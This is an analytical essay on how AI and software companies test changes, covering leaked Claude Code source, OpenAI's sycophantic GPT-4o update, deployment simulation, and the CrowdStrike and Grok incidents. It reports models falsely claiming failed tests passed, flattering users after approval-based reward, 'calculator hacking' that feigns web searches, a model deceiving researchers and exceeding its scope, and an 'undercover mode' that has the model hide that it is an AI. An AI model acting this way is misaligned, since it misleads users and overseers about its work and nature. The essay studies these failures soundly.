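The staff prompt also contained the numerical limits on message length that Anthropic briefly gave customers in April. The leak shows that staff had the limits more than two weeks before customers did, which fits Anthropic's account of its internal testing. According to a comment in the code, numerical limits reduced output tokens by about 1.2% compared with an instruction to be concise. A company can measure that reduction directly from its usage records, but the harm to programming showed up only in broader evaluations.

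### The note about false claims

Dustin's AI Lab reproduces a comment that begins "False-claims mitigation for Capybara v8". The comment gives a false-claims rate of 29 to 30%, compared with 16.7% for "v4". VentureBeat and *Inside Claude Code* report the same numbers, so the comment is almost certainly genuine.

The meaning of the numbers is much less certain. Dustin's AI Lab takes a false claim to mean that the model reports having done something it has not done. This is a sensible guess, but the comment doesn't define the term, and the published accounts don't list the tasks or give the number of trials. A rate of 30% on tasks chosen to elicit false claims would be far less alarming than 30% on ordinary work.

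Capybara was a model not yet available to customers. VentureBeat called it a variant of Claude 4.6. Nolan, whose magazine had obtained a draft announcement by Anthropic, described it as a new tier above Opus, also known inside the company as Mythos. Nolan's description is better supported.

Anthropic appears to have written an instruction to counter the problem. Ralabs links the comment to a passage telling the model to report outcomes faithfully and never to claim that all tests pass when the output shows failures. Other developers reported that this passage was included only when the employee check passed. The published accounts don't give a false-claims rate with the instruction in place, so nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it worked.

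Some readers were indignant that a company would ask for honesty only when its own staff were using the tool. A more mundane explanation is that only staff had Capybara, the model that needed the instruction. The instruction would have had to prevent more than two in five of Capybara's false claims to bring its rate down from about 30% to the older model's 16.7%. An employee using Capybara with the instruction might therefore have had a tool no more honest than the older model was without it. This explanation is incomplete, because the check depends on the build. An employee who chose an older model would also have received the instruction, which could have made the staff version of that model more honest than the public one.

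### The mode that hides AI authorship

The leaked code has an "undercover mode" for employees contributing to public software projects, where anyone can read a change and the message describing it. Kuberwastaken reports that the mode adds instructions to the system prompt forbidding the model to mention codenames, unreleased versions, internal projects or internal chat channels. The instructions also forbid the phrase "Claude Code", any mention that the writer is an AI, and the line crediting Claude as co-author. The mode comes on automatically unless the employee is working in a project on an approved internal list. Employees can force it on but not off.

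Alex Kim, an independent developer, called it reasonable to hide internal codenames but wrote, "Having the AI actively pretend to be human is a different thing." Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* quoted the criticism. Anthropic did not reply to the magazine's request for comment.

Programmers argued about it on Hacker News, in a thread about the leaked code. Defenders pointed out that any customer can turn off the co-author line in the settings, and that most of the mode's instructions concern company secrets. Several thought that the person who submits a change is responsible for it and has no more duty to credit Claude than to credit a text editor. Others replied that an editor does not write the code. One reviewer wanted the label because AI-written code has different kinds of mistakes and needs different checking.

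Kim's distinction seems right. Saying plainly that a change was written with AI would not reveal a codename, so secrecy does not require the model to conceal that it is an AI. The customers' setting is also a weaker precedent than its defenders suggested, because a customer chooses to turn the credit off, while the mode turns it off for every employee by default. But the mode restricts only what the model writes. Employees can still tell a project's maintainers about the AI in their own words, and the leak does not show how often they did so or how many contributions the mode affected.

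The mode also makes it harder to learn how well the staff version works. *Inside Claude Code* suggests that the mode may let Anthropic try advanced models on public projects without revealing them. The maintainers reviewing those changes would then be testing an unreleased model without knowing it. They might well find faults in the code, but they could not link them to the model, and nobody outside the company could later collect the contributions and count how many had gone wrong.

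### A better tool or an earlier test

One popular explanation of the staff build was that Anthropic keeps the better and more honest tool for itself. Another was that its employees are the first to try unproven fixes.

The second account has some direct support. Kuberwastaken quotes a code comment, "un-gate once validated on external via A/B", meaning that engineers should remove the staff-only restriction after a successful comparison on outside users. Ralabs likewise concludes that Anthropic tries the more ambitious prompt on its staff, measures the results and then gives it to customers. One comment about one change cannot establish a policy for the whole program, and Ralabs was inferring Anthropic's motives from its code. But the length limits went from staff to the public soon afterwards, which fits this account.

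It also makes better sense of the honesty instruction. Sending a few more sentences to the model costs very little, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to want its paying customers told that failed tests had passed. But caution made sense, because an instruction that discourages false claims of success might also make a model too timid or make it recheck the same work repeatedly.

The idea that staff get a better tool better explains the verification agent, if it really was limited to staff. A second agent uses a lot of extra computing power, which a company may be willing to provide to its own engineers but not to customers on a fixed monthly subscription. The same idea explains the self-updating documents fairly well. Neither idea explains undercover mode, which protects Anthropic's secrets and would be of little use to anyone else.

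Both explanations can be true of the same instruction, because an unproven fix that works gives employees a better tool until everyone else gets it. Over time, though, test features should reach the public or disappear, while privileges should stay with staff. The pet and the length limits both reached the public within weeks. The honesty instruction would be a more interesting case, and outsiders could follow it without another leak, since Engineer's Codex notes that much of the system prompt had always been readable in the public package. Barbaste and colleagues, writing in July, still had only the March source and warned that the program then on sale might differ from it.

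### What the source could not settle

A program's source code is poor evidence of what happened on anyone's computer. *Claude Code Leaked Source Code Analysis* points out that the leaked code does not readily run without Anthropic's build system and servers. Analysts therefore had to work out from the text which parts were active, and they sometimes disagreed. For example, the same analysis recommends a mode in which one agent directs several others, and says a customer can turn it on with a single setting. *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight* says the compiler removes this mode from the public build, in which case the setting would do nothing.

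It is even harder to tell from the source who had features controlled by server-side flags. d4rkp4ttern found code that clears old tool results from a conversation after an hour without activity. It was off by default, but Anthropic could turn it on from its servers for any account it chose. The source contains the switch and its default, but not a list of the accounts for which Anthropic changed it. Any such list would be on the company's servers.

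Version 2.1.88 came out while the bug that deleted the model's reasoning was live, so the leaked code probably contained it. Ralabs and Engineer's Codex both wrote about how that code manages memory and long conversations, and neither mentioned the bug. They were looking for interesting ideas rather than faults, but the omission suggests that a quick reading can reveal little about a program's behaviour, even to experienced programmers.

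### When the staff prompt hides a fault

If only employees have an instruction that suppresses a fault, their experience will understate how often customers encounter the fault. For example, a new model might make a false claim in 30% of tasks without the honesty instruction and in 10% with it. If the company released the model but kept the instruction for employees, customers would encounter false claims three times as often as the staff figures suggest. Releasing the instruction with the model would remove this source of error.

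Staff reports can also mislead in the opposite direction. While only employees have the new model, they may see more false claims than customers do on the old one, even with the instruction. Failures are also easier to count when the model reports them. An employee whose copy reports two failed tests can log the problem immediately, while a customer whose copy wrongly reports success may find out a week later, or never. The employees' records could then contain more failures than the customers' complaints, even though the employees had the more reliable tool.

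The verification agent could have hidden the deletion bug in a similar way. A model that no longer has its reasons for leaving a shared function alone may change it and break the payroll program. If a second agent then runs the payroll tests and sends the work back, the employee sees a task that took longer than usual and has little reason to suspect that the model is losing its memory. We can only guess whether this happened in March, because Anthropic has not said how many employees had the agent or what it caught.

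An ablation, like those Anthropic ran in April, would measure the effect of such an instruction. Ralabs found a setting in the code that cuts the whole system prompt to little more than one line, which helps engineers tell a fault in the model from a fault in the prompt. But the setting removes every instruction at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of one. The comparison on outside users proposed in the "un-gate" comment would isolate that effect, and would do so under the conditions in which customers work.

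## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

A comment in Claude Code's leaked source proposed testing a staff-only instruction on some outside users before giving it to everyone. OpenAI ran a similar trial in April 2025 on a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Trial users liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company had to withdraw it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

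OpenAI employees tested the new model before its release, and some had doubts about it. Nobody has reported that they had a different build from customers, but they differed from customers in who they were and what they used ChatGPT for.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints started right away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reported that one user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential.

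OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the rest of the timeline. Staff watched early use for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Customers noticed the fault first, as they did with Claude Code a year later, but OpenAI confirmed it in about two days, whereas Anthropic took several weeks. Flattery is easy to recognise in a single reply and share in a screenshot, while a coding agent that has lost its earlier reasoning just seems to make more mistakes.

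Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as an AI model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. The harm can go beyond praising a bad business idea. OpenAI said the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The rollback did not fully solve the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI called the withdrawn version HH internally and replaced it with GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept GG because it was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was available for only about four days,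 so it can't explain most of a problem that lasted through the spring and summer.

### How a reward for approval can teach flattery

OpenAI trains an update partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

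Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often a useful signal, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also give a thumbs-up to answers that please them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can reply honestly or with flattery. The honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while the flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight *w*, a reply's total reward is (1 − *w*) × primary + *w* × thumbs.

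| Weight of the thumbs signal | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply scores higher overall once *w* exceeds one third, although the honest one still scores higher on the primary signal by the same margin as before. Testing each change separately may not be enough, because two changes that each add 0.2 to the weight would leave the honest reply ahead if made alone but put the flattering reply ahead if made together. Similarly, OpenAI reported that its changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data had each looked beneficial alone, but may have made the model sycophantic when combined.

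OpenAI called this an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that teams examined HH and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That is probably the main cause, but OpenAI did not publish the weights or the results of removing one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the other changes contributed.

### Four checks and a decision

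OpenAI had four kinds of check for a new model.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talking to the model and judging how it came across | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
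| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, along with answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, preferences between two replies and patterns of use among a small number of customers | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it. The company also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release approval process. Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and some experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries they were astounded that OpenAI did not have one.

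The accounts differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem. OpenAI said its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A member of the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had said HH felt off. The model was too eager to keep conversations going and used over-the-top language to validate the user. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without recording it as an objection to the launch.

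Some testers had a bad feeling about the update, but its test results were good, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks.

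The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because a company that stopped every release an experienced tester found slightly odd might never release anything. But OpenAI could have investigated the testers' impression before deciding. Staff could have collected the replies that bothered them, written a few dozen similar prompts and counted how often the old and new versions gave undeserved praise. That might have taken a day or two, and would have given OpenAI a measurement to compare with the A/B results.

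### Why the more representative group gave the worse answer

The model designers gave a better warning than the A/B test did, although the customers in the test were much more representative of the public. Those customers used ChatGPT for their own purposes and didn't know what OpenAI was worried about. But the test measured whether they liked the model's replies, which is a poor guide to whether the replies were honest or good for them.

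Testing with more users would not have fixed this. It would have reduced random error, but if people tend to reward flattery, that bias would have remained. The test was also too similar to the training, because OpenAI used thumbs ratings both as a training reward and as one of the test measures. A model trained to earn approval should do well on that measure whether it gives better answers or more compliments.

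Return visits have a similar weakness. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the test were more likely to come back to HH daily. People return to a tool that helps them, but they may also return to one that constantly praises them. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This is a good reason not to treat frequent use as a sign of benefit, though it doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often.

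An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test group of 100,000 people would include about 70 such users. The model being tested could have made all of them worse without visibly changing the average rating.

If the control group was using GG, the comparison also couldn't show how sycophantic the new version was overall, because an A/B test only shows how a new version differs from the current one, and GG was already sycophantic. A company could release a series of updates, each slightly more flattering and slightly more popular than the last, and all of them would pass the test.

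The complaints that ended the release were not representative either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute them to OpenAI's most vocal users, and most customers may still have liked HH when OpenAI withdrew it. People who post about a chatbot see one another's screenshots, and someone who enjoys being called a genius may stop enjoying it after seeing that the chatbot tells other users the same thing.

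### What staff testers were unlikely to encounter

OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The company had seen less of this a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus.

Staff testers can type the same words as someone seeking advice, but they can't easily reproduce that person's situation. Suppose someone who has just quarrelled with their parents asks ChatGPT whether to cut off contact, and it calls the idea brave. A tester who invents the same quarrel may dislike the gushing tone, but won't stop speaking to their parents because of the answer or come back every evening for a month to hear more encouragement. This may be why some of OpenAI's testers objected to the model's style without identifying the danger.

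Long conversations are especially hard to test this way. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade" over the course of them.

Wider staff use would probably not have helped much, and OpenAI did not list it among its checks. Employees use AI mainly for work, and at OpenAI that now mostly means using Codex. People in emotional distress may also be reluctant to discuss it through an employer's account.

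The company had other warnings. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers had worried about people who became attached to Replika, a companion app built on the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." But OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress.

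Employees could also have passed on what they knew from outside work. When OpenAI's head of safety systems gave an internal talk in June about protecting vulnerable users, some colleagues told him about relatives and friends who had had difficult experiences.

### Behaviour as a reason to block a launch

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and an A/B test looked good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

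In September 2026 OpenAI did stop a launch because of a model's behaviour. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar". Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and act beyond its assigned tasks during internal testing. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported a narrower explanation from Saachi Jain, a safety head at OpenAI, who said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and the other about reporting what it had done.

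This is good evidence that behaviour can now stop a release at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that the company would act on a vibe check alone, because the formal evaluation results were bad this time, whereas in April 2025 they were good.

The commercial pressure also remains. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

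OpenAI also planned an "alpha" phase for some releases, in which interested users would try a model early and give direct feedback. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the incident, had already promised to let more users test models before deployment. Volunteers can explain that a model feels manipulative, which they can't do with a thumbs-down. But people who sign up to test chatbots are likely to be enthusiasts, and someone in a crisis is unlikely to volunteer.

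Another approach is to look for faults in conversations that have already happened. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) described how OpenAI uses AI models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsens and to work out whether ChatGPT did something wrong. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. In one conversation found this way, ChatGPT had promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. The method seems less suited to detecting flattery, because flattery may well improve the user's mood.

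### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has also developed a way to test a new model on customers' conversations before any customer uses it. It first called these tests "production evaluations" and now calls the method "deployment simulation".

Suppose a customer has discussed a job offer with the current model and then asks whether to accept. The system keeps the conversation up to that question and has the new model answer in place of the current one. The customer never sees the new answer. Another AI model grades it for known kinds of misbehaviour, while an automated audit looks for new ones. After the release, researchers grade real conversations the same way to check how accurate their forecast of the new model's behaviour was.

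The method doesn't require anyone to guess what customers will ask. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, excluding those of employees. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5 and three of its successors.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares the simulation's forecasts with the company's older tests, which use prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases and nine kinds of disallowed content, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them and the older tests in 7. The simulation's median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times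 in 100,000 messages would be about 15 or 7.

Realistic conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the examples from each group of conventional evaluations.

The method's best result was finding a fault that nobody had thought to test for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". Researchers showed that the audit would have found this before release, but only by simulating the launch afterwards. Williams and colleagues describe the result as limited evidence because it involves a single, fairly common behaviour.

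Old conversations can also trigger a new fault. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on these at a rate similar to that in real use. This is useful for outside researchers, who can't see OpenAI's private data, although the public conversations predicted faults in tool use and longer tasks much less well.

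### Where the forecasts fell short

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the strictest test of the method because the researchers fixed them before looking at the real rates. Overall, they were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation did better than that assumption for behaviours whose rates changed a lot, which matter most in a launch decision, but the researchers could identify those behaviours only after the release.

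Some of the simulation's errors were large. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers can reduce.

The forecast for emotional reliance is more worrying given the April 2025 update. This category covers replies that encourage a harmful dependence on the chatbot. The simulation predicted a small improvement, from GPT-5.2's rate of 12.6 cases per 100,000 replies to 10.6, but the real rate was 32.1, about two and a half times GPT-5.2's. The count of 12 correct directions out of 13 excludes this miss because the older tests had no comparable category.

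Flattery was not among the 20 tracked behaviours. The study also covered only the "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer, and simulated one reply at a time. Early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but a single simulated reply can't show how weeks of agreement affect a person. The researchers also left out Temporary Chats and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and both exclusions may have removed some of the most personal conversations.

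The method also can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each had sent only ten messages a week, a fault at that threshold would have occurred 25,000 times a week.

Deployment simulation would have tested the April 2025 model on the right conversations, including many from people asking for personal advice. But stopping the launch would have depended on the grader or the audit treating excessive agreement as a fault. If neither did, OpenAI could have concluded that the model was fine no matter how many conversations it replayed.

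For coding agents, OpenAI has run simulations based on its employees' work. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 staff sessions with Codex, and had another model imitate the results of commands so that the unreleased model could not damage live systems. In September 2026, OpenAI cited a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks to support its claim that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tasks may represent programming at OpenAI well, but they provide little evidence about how the model would answer someone in distress.

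## Configuration changes at CrowdStrike in 2024 and Grok in 2025

As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI's flattering model reached customers in the form that staff had tested. But a company can also change a program's behaviour after employees have tested it, by sending out a data file or new instructions that none of them has tried. The security company CrowdStrike sent out such a file on 19 July 2024 and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In May and July 2025, changes to the instructions for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, led to two public scandals.

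### Two ways to update one program

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called the Falcon sensor, which monitors their computers for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike can change what the sensor does by releasing a new version or by sending the existing version a channel file, which describes new kinds of suspicious behaviour to look for.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes different release processes for sensor versions and channel files. After automated and manual tests, a new sensor version went to CrowdStrike's own employees, then to customers who had volunteered to get it early, and then to everyone else, though cautious customers could stay one or two versions behind. Channel files went straight to customers after an automated validator checked them.

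Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told Congress in September 2024 that the company sent 10 to 12 of these content updates a day, each to all customers in one session. He said the company had not treated them as code because they contained only configuration information (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025).

Customers who stayed a version or two behind on the sensor still had no control over channel files. Staying that far behind may not have helped on 19 July anyway, because the faulty file crashed every Windows version of the sensor from 7.11 onwards, and 7.11 was almost five months old.

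### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

Each rule in a channel file fills in a template. Version 7.11 introduced a template for detecting attacks that abuse the ways Windows programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between this template's definition, which listed 21 fields, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

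The mismatch did no harm as long as the last field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the sensor then didn't need to look up a 21st value. All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases used a wildcard there, as did the four rules the company sent to customers in March and April.

On 19 July CrowdStrike sent two more rules, one of which checked field 21 for a specific value. The validator approved that rule because it was written to expect 21 values from the sensor, as the template's definition specified. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of its list into other memory and crashed. Because this part of the sensor ran in the kernel, the core of Windows, the crash took down the whole computer rather than just the sensor.

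The file went out at 04:09 UTC, and CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reported Microsoft's estimate that the file had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The affected devices included computers at airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell cited an insurance company's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

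Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed. At first, someone had to restart each one by hand and delete the file. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and about 99% of sensors were online again by 29 July.

CrowdStrike's employees had therefore used the faulty sensor, and could have kept using it for years without a crash, but they had not run the new file. Running it for a few minutes on a few Windows computers in the office would probably have exposed the fault, because the sensor crashed the next time Windows reported the kind of activity the rule covered.

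CrowdStrike certifies each Windows version of the sensor through a Microsoft testing programme, using the newest channel files at the time. It issued 10 to 12 content updates a day, so customers were soon running a combination of sensor and channel files that the certification had not covered.

### What CrowdStrike changed

Several of CrowdStrike's repairs dealt with the specific fault. The company's build tools now check that a template's definition matches the number of values in the code. The sensor checks the length of its list before reading from it, and the automated tests put a non-wildcard value in every field. Any one of these measures would probably have prevented the crash.

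CrowdStrike's change to how it releases channel files is more useful against faults that nobody has anticipated. The files now go first to the company's own systems, then to early adopters, then to other customers. At each stage, CrowdStrike waits and checks for crashes and other problems. Customers can delay the files further or refuse them. Cybersecurity Dive had also concluded from the preliminary review that CrowdStrike needed dogfooding and canary releases.

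Meyers told Congress that the company now treated this content as code, and that he did not believe this was an industry standard. Swalwell pointed out, however, that another security company, Symantec, had crashed its customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007 and had then begun to release updates incrementally.

### The Grok incidents

Users of the social network X can tag @grok in a post, and the bot replies in public. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, the bot began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever people had asked. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives examples, including replies to questions about a baseball player's salary and the renaming of HBO's streaming service.

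xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that the change had "circumvented" the company's review process for prompts. xAI did not say who had made the change. It doesn't seem to have published an end time either, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the replies stopped within a few hours.

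xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitoring the bot's answers around the clock. It had reason to worry about its review process. In February it had blamed another employee for an unapproved instruction, which made Grok ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. X users were the first to spot both changes, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

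The July incident began with an apparently authorised software update. A personal website, *Groks instructies*, reproduces xAI's explanation, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the main points. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code "upstream" of the bot, which runs before a request reaches the language model. The update unexpectedly added a set of instructions that the company had stopped using.

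The next day Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and described how to break into a user's house and assault him. xAI noticed the bad replies that morning but did not switch the bot off until 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

Engineers then used ablations to find the instructions responsible. They blamed three passages, which Willison (2025) quoted: a statement that the bot was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct, an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply like a human and be engaging. These instructions led the bot to join in when a thread already contained hateful posts.

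xAI said that the underlying model had not changed and that its other Grok services were unaffected. An employee who used Grok only in its own app would have seen nothing wrong.

A change to Grok's published prompt may also have contributed. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had added a line over the 4 July weekend telling the bot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The old instructions probably contributed more, because they came into use only hours before the worst replies, while the new line had been in the prompt for at least a day. But the two were similar and may have reinforced each other. xAI did not publish the results of its ablations, so outsiders cannot separate their effects.

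The July incident also exposed a weakness in the promise to publish prompts. Readers of the published prompts would presumably not have seen the old instructions, because the upstream code added them separately.

### What xAI disclosed about testing

xAI's July statement described its usual process. The company evaluates a new model, connects it to @grok and tests the two together. This includes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, and trials of the system prompt against the range of people who use X.

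The statement did not say whether the upstream update had gone through any of this, whether employees had tried the updated bot before the public did, or whether the update had reached all of X at once.

Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told members of Congress in an August letter that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple", Jewish Insider reported. She wrote that it had deviated sharply from the company's rigorous processes and that xAI conducts "extensive evaluations" before any update. Either those evaluations failed to detect this update's effect, or xAI did not run them and so does not evaluate every update. Lim's description of the update as "unintended" suggests that xAI skipped them, but this is only an inference.

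The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked what tests xAI completed before public updates, and whether it had followed a different process for the 14 May change to Grok's prompt. xAI had already acknowledged that this change bypassed review, but had not said whether anyone had tried the new prompt before it went live.

In July, xAI deleted the old instructions and rewrote the system around them. It then tested the bot on simulations of the threads that had provoked the hateful replies, and added monitoring and checks before release. Simulating those threads was a good way to confirm the repair. If xAI had run the faulty update on a sample of hostile threads from X before releasing it, it might have found the problem.

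### When data and instructions act like code

| Incident | What changed | Time live | Known checks beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | One rule in a data file | 78 minutes | Automated validation, but no trial on staff computers |
| Grok, May 2025 | The system prompt | A few hours | None disclosed, and the change bypassed review |
| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions, added by new upstream code | 16 hours | None disclosed for this update |

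The CrowdStrike update changed a rule stored as data, and the Grok update changed instructions written in ordinary English. Both altered what a program did on customers' screens as much as new code could have. Outsiders can learn more about the cause of the CrowdStrike failure because the company published a detailed account of its testing. Meyers also testified that CrowdStrike began trying content updates on its own staff only after the crash. Nobody outside xAI can say with any confidence how Grok's changes were tested or whether staff tried them first.

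Prompts are also harder to check than channel files. A validator can count fields, and CrowdStrike's would have caught the mismatch if it had counted the right ones. No such check exists for a sentence like "Reply to the post just like a human", which looks harmless and caused problems only in certain threads. Engineers have to test such a sentence by running the model with it on realistic conversations. Even then they can miss a fault, as Anthropic did despite testing Claude Code's length limits for weeks.

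AI companies face this problem constantly, because they can change a prompt or a server-side flag for every user without releasing a new version. A flag can also activate something that has long been dormant. The Falcon sensor contained its mismatch for almost five months before a rule triggered it, and xAI's software still contained instructions that the company had abandoned. Deleting unused instructions takes little work and prevents a later update from reactivating them by accident.

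Safety procedures built around new models can miss configuration changes. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) applies the company's risk management to "various checkpoints or versions of a model", before and after release. Neither Grok incident involved a new version of the model, so a test that xAI ran only on new versions would not have caught either.

### Speed against staging

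CrowdStrike had a serious reason for sending channel files to everyone at once. Attackers change their methods quickly, sometimes minute by minute according to *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024), and a computer without the latest rules may not recognise a new attack. Meyers compared the benefit to community immunity, because an attack that fails against one customer helps CrowdStrike protect the rest. Delaying updates for some customers reduces that benefit.

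AI companies also have emergencies. In April 2025, OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's flattery with a quick edit to its system prompt before it could restore the old model. After users of xAI's coding tool, Grok Build, complained, xAI stopped keeping their data by default. Willison quotes the company's statement that this applied to all users from the same date. Releasing either change slowly would have left most customers with a known problem for longer.

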